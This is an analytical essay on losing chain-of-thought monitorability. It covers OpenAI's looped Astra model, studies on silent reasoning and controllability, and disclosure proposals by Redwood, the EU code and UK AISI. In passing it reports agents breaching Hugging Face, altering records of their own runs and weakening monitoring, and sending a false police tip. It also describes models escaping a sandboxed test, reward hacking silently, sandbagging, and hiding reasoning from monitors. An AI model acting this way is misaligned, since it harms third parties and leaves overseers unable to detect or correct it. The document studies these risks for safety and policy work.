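An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an earlier alert, on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Another team had seen an agent use the message board a month earlier. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes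 that the alert was false.

A monitor without access to the agents' reasoning might also have prevented the breach. The June alert came from network activity, and OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a system that reviews tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The breach is therefore strong evidence for running monitors on every capable agent, and weaker evidence that preventing such attacks requires readable reasoning. The reasoning was harder to replace when investigators later wanted to know why the agents had carried out the breach.

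OpenAI responded by relying more on the chain of thought, and it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all work in which Astra-class models use tools. The July agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, whereas Astra writes less and can leave out more when told to avoid detection. The same monitor might therefore give less warning of a similar attack by Astra.

### How large the gain was

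OpenAI has not published a comparison showing what it gained in return. It probably tested looping on smaller models before committing to an expensive training run.

Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Those figures are too optimistic for Astra, since some of the best-known results, such as Ouro's, compare models by parameter count rather than computation. One commentator quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guessed that a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters might perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion. That would cut the memory needed for the parameters by more than a quarter, but it would not necessarily save any computation.

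Loopie's gain, equivalent to roughly 30% less time for the same work, is a better guide. Astra's gain could be larger or smaller because its design and hardware may be quite different.

### An illustrative cost comparison

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year running AI agents, and looping would cut this by 30%. The agents attempt something seriously harmful 100 times a year. Monitors catch 90 of these attempts with the ordinary model but only 70 with the looped model, so the number missed rises from 10 to 30. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that looping reduces detection this much.

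A fall from 90% to 70% may sound modest, but it triples the number of missed cases. Looping is worthwhile if

*S* > *N* × (*d*₀ − *d*₁) × *H*

where *S* is the yearly saving, *N* is the number of attempts, *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the detection rates without and with looping, and *H* is the average harm from a missed case. Here the company saves $30 million and misses 20 more cases, so it breaks even if each does $1.5 million of harm. If the average is higher, looping costs more than it saves.

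Changing one assumption at a time moves that threshold a long way:

| Changed assumption | Extra missed cases | Break-even harm per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $1.5 million |
| Looping saves 10%, not 30% | 20 | $0.5 million |
| The agents make 1,000 attempts, not 100 | 200 | $0.15 million |
| Better alignment halves the attempts, with or without looping | 10 | $3 million |
| Looping causes only a quarter of the fall in detection | 5 | $6 million |
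| A second monitor catches 80% of what the first misses | 4 | $7.5 million |

OpenAI's position resembles the last three rows. The company says that Astra is better aligned, that architecture explains little of the loss of monitorability, and that its monitors also check actions. If all three claims are right, looping could be worthwhile even when missed cases do serious harm. However, monitoring actions helps only with misbehaviour that leaves evidence in them, which sandbagging often does not.

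Better alignment alone also doesn't justify looping. A company that could halve the number of attempts through training could do so without looping, and would then miss 5 cases a year instead of 15 with looping.

The average harm is the hardest figure to estimate, because one rare disaster can outweigh all the other cases combined. If every missed case does $50,000 of damage, the 20 extra cases cost $1 million a year and looping is clearly worthwhile. If one case in 100 instead does $500 million of damage, the average rises to about $5 million and the expected cost to about $101 million a year, more than three times the saving. A company could watch its agents for months without seeing such a case, and conclude from its records that the trade was worthwhile.

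The answer also depends on who bears the harm. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the breach, and had no say in how OpenAI monitored its agents. If the company in the example pays for only a tenth of the damage, its break-even point rises from $1.5 million of damage per case to $15 million. If the damage per case falls between those figures, looping would be profitable for the company but harmful overall, and a competitor would face the same incentive.

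## Losses of monitorability from ordinary scaling and training: two studies from late 2026

Pachocki named better pretraining as one reason chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable. If he is right, developers can't preserve monitorability just by avoiding looped designs, because every developer tries to improve pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of better pretraining and three other possible causes. In December, UK AISI reported on how monitorability was changing in models from several developers.

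### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

OpenAI studied how four parts of a model's development affect two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability.

| Part of development | Proxy affected | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No-CoT capability | Improves as the base model's perplexity falls |
| Architecture | No-CoT capability | Improves with some changes |
| Reinforcement learning | CoT controllability | Can increase |
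| Training on model-generated data | CoT controllability | Can increase |

A base model is the model that pretraining produces, before any later training.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that monitoring the chain of thought works because transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and because models struggle to suppress information even when told to. Each proxy corresponds to one of these reasons, since greater no-CoT capability weakens the first and greater controllability weakens the second.

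OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This forecast is based on what models are able to do. OpenAI's 2025 tests measured monitoring directly and found that reinforcement learning made little difference in two frontier training runs. The two results are compatible, since a model could gain the ability to hide its reasoning without using it. Astra makes the forecast more credible because both proxies rose sharply in that model and monitors reading its chain of thought caught less.

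The study partly supports OpenAI's defence of Astra, since it suggests that much of the loss of monitorability would have happened with any design. But given its finding on architecture, it doesn't rule out looping as a cause of some of the loss.

### Why lower perplexity reduces the need to write

During pretraining, a model has to predict each token of a text that someone else wrote, without writing out any working of its own first. Authors leave out much of their working too. For example, a document might say "Tickets cost £14 each, so the party of 23 paid £322" without showing the multiplication. To give "322" a high probability, the model has to do the multiplication in its layers, unless it has memorised the answer.

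Many texts depend on reasoning steps that the writer left out. A mathematician skips a line of a proof that readers can fill in, and a programmer uses the right variable because they remember what the code has done so far. Training a model to predict such text therefore rewards it for working out the missing steps silently, within a single forward pass. Later training teaches the model to write out its reasoning, but it can still use the silent reasoning it learned earlier.

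A large gain in silent reasoning may barely change perplexity. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a text depend on an unwritten step. A better model raises the probability it gives these tokens from 0.1 to 0.5 and predicts the rest as well as before. Then

new perplexity / old perplexity = exp( −0.02 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ) ≈ 0.968

A perplexity of 6.00 would fall to about 5.81, only 3% lower, even though the model would assign five times as much probability to the results of unwritten reasoning. Another model could achieve the same reduction without reasoning any better if it predicted every token slightly better, perhaps because it had learned more names and phrases. How closely perplexity tracks no-CoT capability therefore has to be measured.

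### The December compilation

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, compiles evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. It concludes that lowering perplexity reliably increases this ability, and that architectural improvements can increase it further.

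Some of its figures appear in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical digest written by an AI model, so they warrant some caution. According to the digest, the evidence includes a check on 25 open-weight models. The compilation puts the no-CoT time horizon of an internal OpenAI model at 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) and projects an hour by 2027 if the trend holds. The "Think Fast" team had forecast 25 minutes by 2030.

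A correlation doesn't establish that lower perplexity causes the improvement. Newer models usually have lower perplexity, but they also tend to have more recent data and more extensive later training. The argument from unwritten steps makes a causal link plausible, but some of the gain could come from these other changes.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, separated the effect of perplexity from that of other progress, although he measured general capability and not reasoning without a chain of thought. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted the equation

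capability score = *a* + *b* × log(perplexity) + *c* × release date

The capability score was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The equation explained 90% of the variation between models. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) as the 13.3 points a year for the leading open-weight models. Measuring perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of other material made little difference.

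Ivanov was responding to OpenAI's proposal to pace AI development by capping perplexity. His estimate implies that a cap would at most roughly halve the rate of progress. He is unsure whether this would hold for closed models, or once a cap left developers only later training and longer reasoning as ways to improve their models. Developers might also raise perplexity artificially. In his example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable.

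A perplexity cap might slow the growth of no-CoT capability, but it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, so the cap could protect one of the two things monitoring depends on while weakening the other. According to Barlark's summary of the compilation, halting the growth of no-CoT capability would probably require halting improvements in perplexity, but this would not be enough.

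#### The request to publish the relationship

In the post, draganover's main request is that all frontier laboratories publish the relationship between their base models' perplexities and no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. Anthropic has also released perplexity scores. With both sets of figures, outsiders could check whether a new model's no-CoT time horizon had grown about as much as its perplexity would predict. If it had grown much more, they would have reason to ask what else the developer had changed.

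An unusual model pulls a trend line towards itself, especially if there are few other models and it lies at the end of the range. By Barlark's account, OpenAI's published trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look typical. In the compilation's fit to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another.

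Those figures may overstate the gap. If the earlier models happened to fall very close to the line, even a modest improvement would be many standard deviations from it. Still, the figures suggest that better text prediction doesn't account for all of Astra's gain. The rest could come from looping or from OpenAI's changes to data and training.

Outsiders would struggle to produce such figures, because developers don't always let customers turn reasoning off. The compilation excluded Claude models that reasoned on more than 10% of samples despite instructions not to. For the others, it marked any answer that followed written reasoning as wrong. This rule could understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to answer some of those questions without written reasoning.

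### How ordinary training could increase control

OpenAI's finding on reinforcement learning contrasts with its March result, in which training on maths made a small open model much less able to control its reasoning. At the time, OpenAI didn't know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low. It had also run an automated search for prompts that would help models control their reasoning. The improvements transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as being told to leave out the spaces between words, so the models did not seem to have a general ability that the right prompt could bring out.

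Both results could be correct. Training on maths alone doesn't reward a model for following instructions about style, and may weaken its tendency to do so. Large developers train on a much wider range of tasks, many of which do reward following instructions closely. Since the same weights usually produce the answer and the chain of thought, a model that learns to follow instructions more closely in its answers may also do so in its chain of thought. This would explain how controllability could rise even though no grader reads the reasoning, but it remains a hypothesis.

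Reinforcement learning could also reduce monitorability without increasing controllability. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that, apart from the pressure to be brief, random noise in training could make a model's reasoning drift, even if no grader sees that reasoning.

Models can also gain more control over their reasoning in a simpler way, by training on model-generated data. If the data includes reasoning that follows instructions about its own wording, a new model can learn to do the same by imitation. A small amount of such data may be enough, since only 240 examples raised controllability in Nishimura-Gasparian's fine-tuning experiment. A developer could therefore keep every chain of thought away from its graders and still pass this ability on to its next model through the training data. The cause would be harder to find than a grading error, because no single step breaks a rule.

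### UK AISI's forecast and what it found

UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* report of May 2026 forecast how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Taylor and colleagues then checked the forecast against the frontier models that AISI tested before release. The forecast was right about the direction of change, and some of the properties that support monitoring weakened faster than AISI had anticipated. The most striking change was in no-CoT capability, where Astra far exceeded every earlier model tested.

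#### Leaving things out of the chain of thought

For the December report, researchers asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute's September test of Astra had shown a similar pattern.

The results of Van Deventer and colleagues suggested that this ability is more relevant to hiding a plan than control over style is. However, the institute limited its finding to models given explicit instructions, and gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

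#### Awareness of being evaluated

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

As with Astra, the 96% figure makes Mythos 5.2's good behaviour in the test less reassuring. It doesn't mean that the model concluded in nearly every run that it was being tested, or that doing so changed its behaviour. It also can't be compared with the lower figures for Astra, which came from different tests.

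If a model writes less when it believes someone is reading, as Astra did in one of OpenAI's experiments, a monitorability test may not show how it reasons in ordinary use. Researchers also usually rely on a model's chain of thought to learn whether it suspects it is being tested. If a future model mentioned being tested in only 10% of runs, it might be less suspicious than Mythos 5.2, or it might have stopped writing its suspicions down.

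#### Evidence from actions

A simulated test examined whether models could escape a restricted environment while a monitor saw only their actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier models did, but it still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

Reasoning was still useful in some serious real cases. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken monitoring of the company's internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

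### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网. The decline is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models.

The model's safety card, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also describes an experiment on a possible cause. Google DeepMind analysed a small training run in which the reasoning was exposed to reward pressure. Over the run, features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

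If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the number of hacks, silent ones became about four times as common:

(1.26 × 36.4) / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the reward process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But the run was not part of any production model's training, so it doesn't establish why Argon itself became less monitorable.

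Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, controlled its chain of thought better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody noticed this when the model came out because CoT-Control did not yet exist. Even the weaker Gemini models generally had more control than OpenAI's models.

This complicates the view that controllability simply rises with intelligence. If a weaker model from one company can have more control than a stronger model from another, differences in the companies' training probably matter a great deal. That is somewhat encouraging, because developers may be able to find and reverse the responsible training choices, while giving up better pretraining would be much harder.

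### How much depends on architecture

UK AISI tested finished models from several companies, so its results are better evidence that the decline is widespread. OpenAI's results are better evidence of what caused the decline, because the company could examine how it had built its own models.

The case that a developer can lose monitorability with a conventional design is strongest for no-CoT capability. Pretraining aims to improve prediction, there is a clear reason why better prediction should improve silent reasoning, and the two are correlated in open models as well as OpenAI's. OpenAI's findings and the fine-tuning experiment both show that training can raise controllability without a change of architecture. It is less clear how much these abilities reduce what monitors catch. The most detailed evidence of such a loss comes from Astra, but Astra has an unusual architecture.

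A conventional design therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stay monitorable, but architecture still matters. If the compilation's trend is right, Astra can do considerably more without writing out its reasoning than its perplexity predicts. A developer that adopted looping might lose as much monitorability in one generation as it would have lost over several generations of ordinary scaling.

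### Why long reasoning is still easier to monitor

UK AISI found that monitoring remains useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. The second part of this finding follows from how the two proxies combine. Suppose a plan requires *k* passages of incriminating reasoning that the model can't do silently. If it can keep the evidence out of each passage with probability *c*, and slips in different passages are independent, then

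P(no slip) = *c*^*k*

With invented values for *c* and *k*, the chance of writing the whole plan without a slip is:

| Passages the model has to write | 95% control per passage | 99% control per passage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 25 | 28% | 78% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

A model with 95% control would usually make at least one revealing slip in a 50-passage plan. If it learned to do half of that reasoning silently, its chance of avoiding a slip would rise from 8% to 28%. Better control alone would raise the chance to 61%, and the two together would raise it to 78%. Each proxy on its own can therefore understate the risk from a model that improves on both.

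Real slips are unlikely to be independent, and a monitor can miss one. Some plans may also need little incriminating reasoning, even if they take a long time to carry out. But the calculation shows why long tasks could stop being safe quite suddenly. A rise in control from 95% to 99% would look small on a short test, but over 50 passages it would make the model almost eight times as likely to avoid slipping at all.

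UK AISI saw no sign that the trends would reverse on their own, and warned that monitors may reliably catch fewer kinds of misbehaviour from actions or written reasoning alone.

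## Redwood Research's reporting proposal and other rules for disclosing losses of monitorability

Most of what the public knows about Astra's looping comes from a news report and a few posts by OpenAI's staff. Outsiders can rarely find out more themselves because they see only the reasoning a company chooses to show. Anyone can read the full chain of thought of an open model such as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Anthropic exposed the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1-preview. Ordinary users of Astra get a summary or, as UK AISI found, sometimes nothing. If a new version of a closed model began leaving incriminating steps out of its reasoning, its customers would probably not notice.

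Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, recommends that developers provide verified reports on architecture, share evidence about monitorability, and publish a policy on trading monitorability for performance.

### Reports on architecture

Redwood wants companies to report regularly on how much reasoning their models' architectures would let them do without writing it out. It suggests measuring this by opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can perform between readable points, because a company can report this without describing the model's design.

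Depth is less informative about communication between agents, because one agent could send part of its KV cache to another. This would transfer a lot of information in a form nobody can read while adding little to the depth. Redwood therefore also wants companies to disclose whether their agents exchange activations, store shared memories as activations or receive parts of one another's caches.

A company could also, or instead, report how much a new design improves its models' no-CoT capability. Redwood suggests measuring this on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index and comparing the gain with the gain in overall capability. As an invented example, suppose that in past models, a 10-point rise in the overall score came with a 5-point rise in the no-CoT score. If a new architecture adds 4 points overall, the trend predicts a no-CoT gain of 2 points. A gain of 6 would mean that the design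 improves no-CoT reasoning far more than ordinary progress does. The company would first fine-tune the model on similar tasks, so that a low score didn't just reflect a lack of practice at answering immediately.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. In December 2026, for example, the threshold would be the best public models of June. Specialised image generators would be exempt, but sufficiently capable research prototypes would be covered even if the company never planned to release them.

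Redwood includes prototypes partly so that public understanding of new architectures can keep up with the research. It also notes that a company can abandon a design more easily at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, also supports scrutiny before release, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

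#### Depth as a multiple of an open model's

Pachocki compared Astra's depth with that of GPT-4, which is secret. Redwood suggests comparing with an open model, because anyone can calculate its depth.

Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. An imaginary company's main model runs 60 layers twice, and its research prototype runs 60 layers eight times. Both of the company's models have 16,384 activations per token in each layer and accept texts of about a million tokens. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, each layer adds 56 + 20 + 17 = 93 steps to the depth of the company's models and 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 to Gemma's.

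| Model | Layers per token, counting repeats | Depth | Multiple of Gemma's depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,332 | 1.0 |
| Main model | 120 | 11,160 | 2.1 |
| Research prototype | 480 | 44,640 | 8.4 |

The company would publish the multiples and its method but could keep the other figures secret. A competitor who saw a multiple of 2.1 couldn't tell whether the model ran 60 layers twice or 120 layers once. This protects the design but leaves open Greenblatt's question of whether a company could easily run the same model at much greater depth.

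Redwood would have the company publish the depth of its typical, widely used models and the largest depth among all models with more than trivial use. If staff used the prototype regularly, the company would have to publish the prototype's depth of 8.4. A report on released models alone would omit that figure.

The company has to calculate both models' depths with the same method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' more detailed count gives Gemma a depth of 11,662. If the company divided its main model's depth of 11,160 by that number, the model would look slightly shallower than Gemma. Redwood also asks any company that rearranges the calculation to get a lower depth for its own model to do the same for the open model.

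The multiple also depends on whether the company counts every path. If the main model's first loop could read what its second loop had stored for earlier tokens, the hidden chain would grow by about 60 layers per token. After 1,000 tokens, the multiple would be about 1,000 instead of 2.1.

#### Verification without the design

Redwood thinks an outside evaluator could verify the figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report wrongdoing directly to the evaluator. For instance, the evaluator could ask engineers separately whether they had worked on any model deeper than the published maximum. The engineers could answer yes or no without describing the model. A company could sustain a false report only if everyone who knew the truth lied or stayed silent.

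### Shared evidence and a published policy

Because a model may use little of the depth its design permits, Redwood also asks companies to publish their views on how monitorable their near-frontier models are and how this varies with architecture and training, along with their evidence. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. They would then publish their findings, leaving out only what would reveal intellectual property.

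This would happen about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increased the depth of a near-frontier model. The independent check would answer much of Davies and Bearman's complaint that developers' reports rest on private tests.

The published policy would explain:

- which architectures the company thinks could greatly increase hidden reasoning, and how it would identify them;
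- what test results would convince it that such an architecture does not in fact reduce monitorability;
- how it plans to trade performance against monitorability when it develops new architectures.

Companies would also disclose roughly how much research computing and how many researchers they devote to such architectures. If a company promised caution but put a third of its research computing into deep looping, it would then have to explain the discrepancy.

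In Astra's system card, OpenAI promises to limit further loss of monitoring but doesn't specify the limit. Redwood's proposal would require OpenAI to explain how it weighs such losses against other considerations. But the proposal doesn't set a limit either, so a company could comply by publishing a very permissive policy.

### The industry brief

The Frontier Model Forum asks for less. In its January 2026 brief, it recommends standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful a model's reasoning is, with results reported in model cards "as appropriate", which leaves each company to decide what to report. It doesn't call for outside review of the results or for reports on unreleased prototypes.

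The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish internal chains of thought, because public scrutiny would encourage them to tidy the text. This is a good reason not to publish raw reasoning, but it applies much less to sharing it with evaluators in confidence.

The Forum gives process supervision, in which developers reward individual steps of a model's reasoning, as an example of when other considerations might override its advice. It says this may prove the right approach even if it makes the chain of thought harder to monitor. A developer with a reason to train on the chain of thought could therefore do so and still follow the brief.

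### What the EU code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is closer to a real reporting duty. Developers of the most capable models can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market.

The code requires signatories to provide information that helps the AI Office understand whether a model materially changes the landscape of systemic risks. One example is information about how well safeguards work, such as "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". The measures on Model Reports do not use the word "monitorability", require a particular test or set a threshold. The wording is therefore narrower than *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) suggests when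 it says the code turns the 2025 paper's request for monitorability reports into a filing to the AI Office.

Legibility is also only part of monitorability. If a model like Astra wrote readable reasoning but left out more of the evidence, a company could argue that the model's chain of thought was about as legible as before. The code's guidance favours reading its rules in light of their purpose, which would support reporting the loss anyway.

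The code covers architecture better. The report must include a high-level description of the model's design and how it differs from the company's other models. The code also gives a summary of any new architecture that materially improves efficiency or capability as an example of relevant information, and this could well cover looping. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of the architecture and give it to the AI Office on request. The Office could therefore learn how many loops a model uses and whether they share a cache, even if the company publishes neither.

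Companies send the report to the Office unredacted, except for anything national security law requires them to withhold. If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can allow a delay of up to 15 business days, but an interim report must already include the information on material changes. Companies publish a public summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

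#### Evaluators and unreleased models

Signatories also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and, "if available", to those models' chains of thought. Models that are about as safe as an earlier one are exempt. The access requirement comes close to Redwood's request for outside experiments, but access to a chain of thought is less useful when the model writes little in it.

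Redwood's proposal and the code also select models differently. Redwood's proposal goes by a model's capabilities, while the AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). More importantly, the code requires a Model Report only for a released model, so a prototype that stays inside the company wouldn't need one. The report must outline the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months and how future models may differ, so it could give the AI Office some warning of a deeper design.

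### The UK's work on best practice

The British government has so far chosen to develop good practice before making rules. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, followed a commitment by the prime minister to work towards standards for secure development and "appropriate transparency". AISI says that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Much the same concern led Redwood to include prototypes in its proposal.

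UK AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, but that the practices it develops with them could later inform formal standards. A reasonable argument for setting standards later is that one written now might lock in a bad test, since UK AISI's December primer notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work. But a company doesn't need a perfect test to disclose that it has doubled a model's depth or that its own monitors are catching less. Governments could require those disclosures first and standardise the tests later.

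### Accountability in law

Courts and regulators may need evidence of why an AI agent acted as it did. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that AI shouldn't be made more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. They cite a series of incidents in 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, which they call a conspiracy. In others, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of another organisation's test environment and hacked several companies.

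The police tip shows why an agent's reasoning could matter in law. An agent might send a false tip because it had made a mistake, was lying to finish a task, or had followed instructions someone planted in a document. The message could be identical in all three cases, but a court might assign responsibility differently. An agent's reasoning can also help establish what a developer could have known, as with the warning signs OpenAI later found in its training records.

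Courts can sometimes decide cases without a readable record of an AI system's reasoning. They often infer people's intentions from their conduct, and legislators can make a company liable for harm whatever caused it. A chain of thought also may not reflect the reasoning that led to the system's actions, so a court shouldn't treat it as a confession. Readable reasoning is therefore more important for working out what went wrong than for compensating victims.

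Liability could also lead developers to prefer models that write out less of their reasoning, because victims could use that reasoning as evidence in a lawsuit. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring companies to keep records of their agents' reasoning, or by letting courts count missing records against them.

### Trade secrets, weak proxies and competitors

Redwood accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies this. Disclosing a multiple such as 2.1 would reveal little, but the prototype's 8.4 is more sensitive because it would give every competitor reason to think that deep looping works in a capable model. Disclosing it could even encourage the race that both OpenAI and its critics fear. Companies could give such figures only to a regulator or evaluator, but other scientists would then have less information to study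 the trade-off.

Astra also shows how misleading a single proxy can be. A report on its depth alone would have looked reassuring, even though its no-CoT capability was cause for alarm. Companies could also optimise for whichever number they had to publish, for instance by holding depth constant while improving silent reasoning through better pretraining. Depth is a useful early warning that takes little effort to report, but the outside experiments would reveal more about whether monitors still work.

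Competitors may also refuse to take part. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem in which everyone might benefit if developers kept their models monitorable, but each developer might give up monitorability for fear of losing to the others. They argue that the choice among voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements should depend on the size of the monitorability tax. If the tax is small, published scores and social pressure might be enough. If it is large, a company that accepts it will probably want assurance that its competitors have accepted it too.

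Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments build the means of verification now, before anyone knows which kind of agreement will be needed. They also want outside researchers to develop ways to monitor new architectures in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

Disclosure can help even if it isn't binding. A verified figure could have quickly corrected the mistaken early reports about Astra. Outsiders would also notice if a company refused to report, and they could calculate the depth of any model whose developer released the weights. But these measures would not stop someone determined to cheat. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI models in use, including chain-of-thought monitorability, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

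### Reliance on staff

Redwood's method of verification works only if employees are willing to talk. Suppose 20 people know that a published figure is false, and each independently has a 10% chance of telling the evaluator. Then

P(at least one tells) = 1 − (1 − 0.10)²⁰ ≈ 88%

If fear of losing their jobs reduced each person's chance to 3%, the result would fall to about 46%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the method depends on staff feeling safe.

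On 9 October 2026, a month after Redwood published its proposal, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged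 open disagreement about safety.

These accounts don't settle why OpenAI dismissed them. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, especially if they are unsure which conversations could get them fired. A company that relied on interviews for verification could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing beforehand what its staff may tell the evaluator.

The EU code offers limited protection to people who report risks. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is that companies don't retaliate against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks. A private evaluator such as METR is probably not a competent authority, so the example probably doesn't cover people who report to one.

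GovAI's September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an approach that would depend less on staff volunteering information. Independent evaluators would get access to a company's systems, staff and documents similar to what an employee has. The chief executives of frontier AI companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments. GovAI recommends that the assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear procedures for escalating concerns.

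It suggests starting with monitoring of internal agents, security controls on them, and model alignment. To verify reports on depth, companies would have to extend the assessments to architecture. An evaluator could then inspect a prototype's design directly, which would make a false report much harder to sustain. But the company would have to trust the evaluator with details that Redwood's interviews would let it keep secret.
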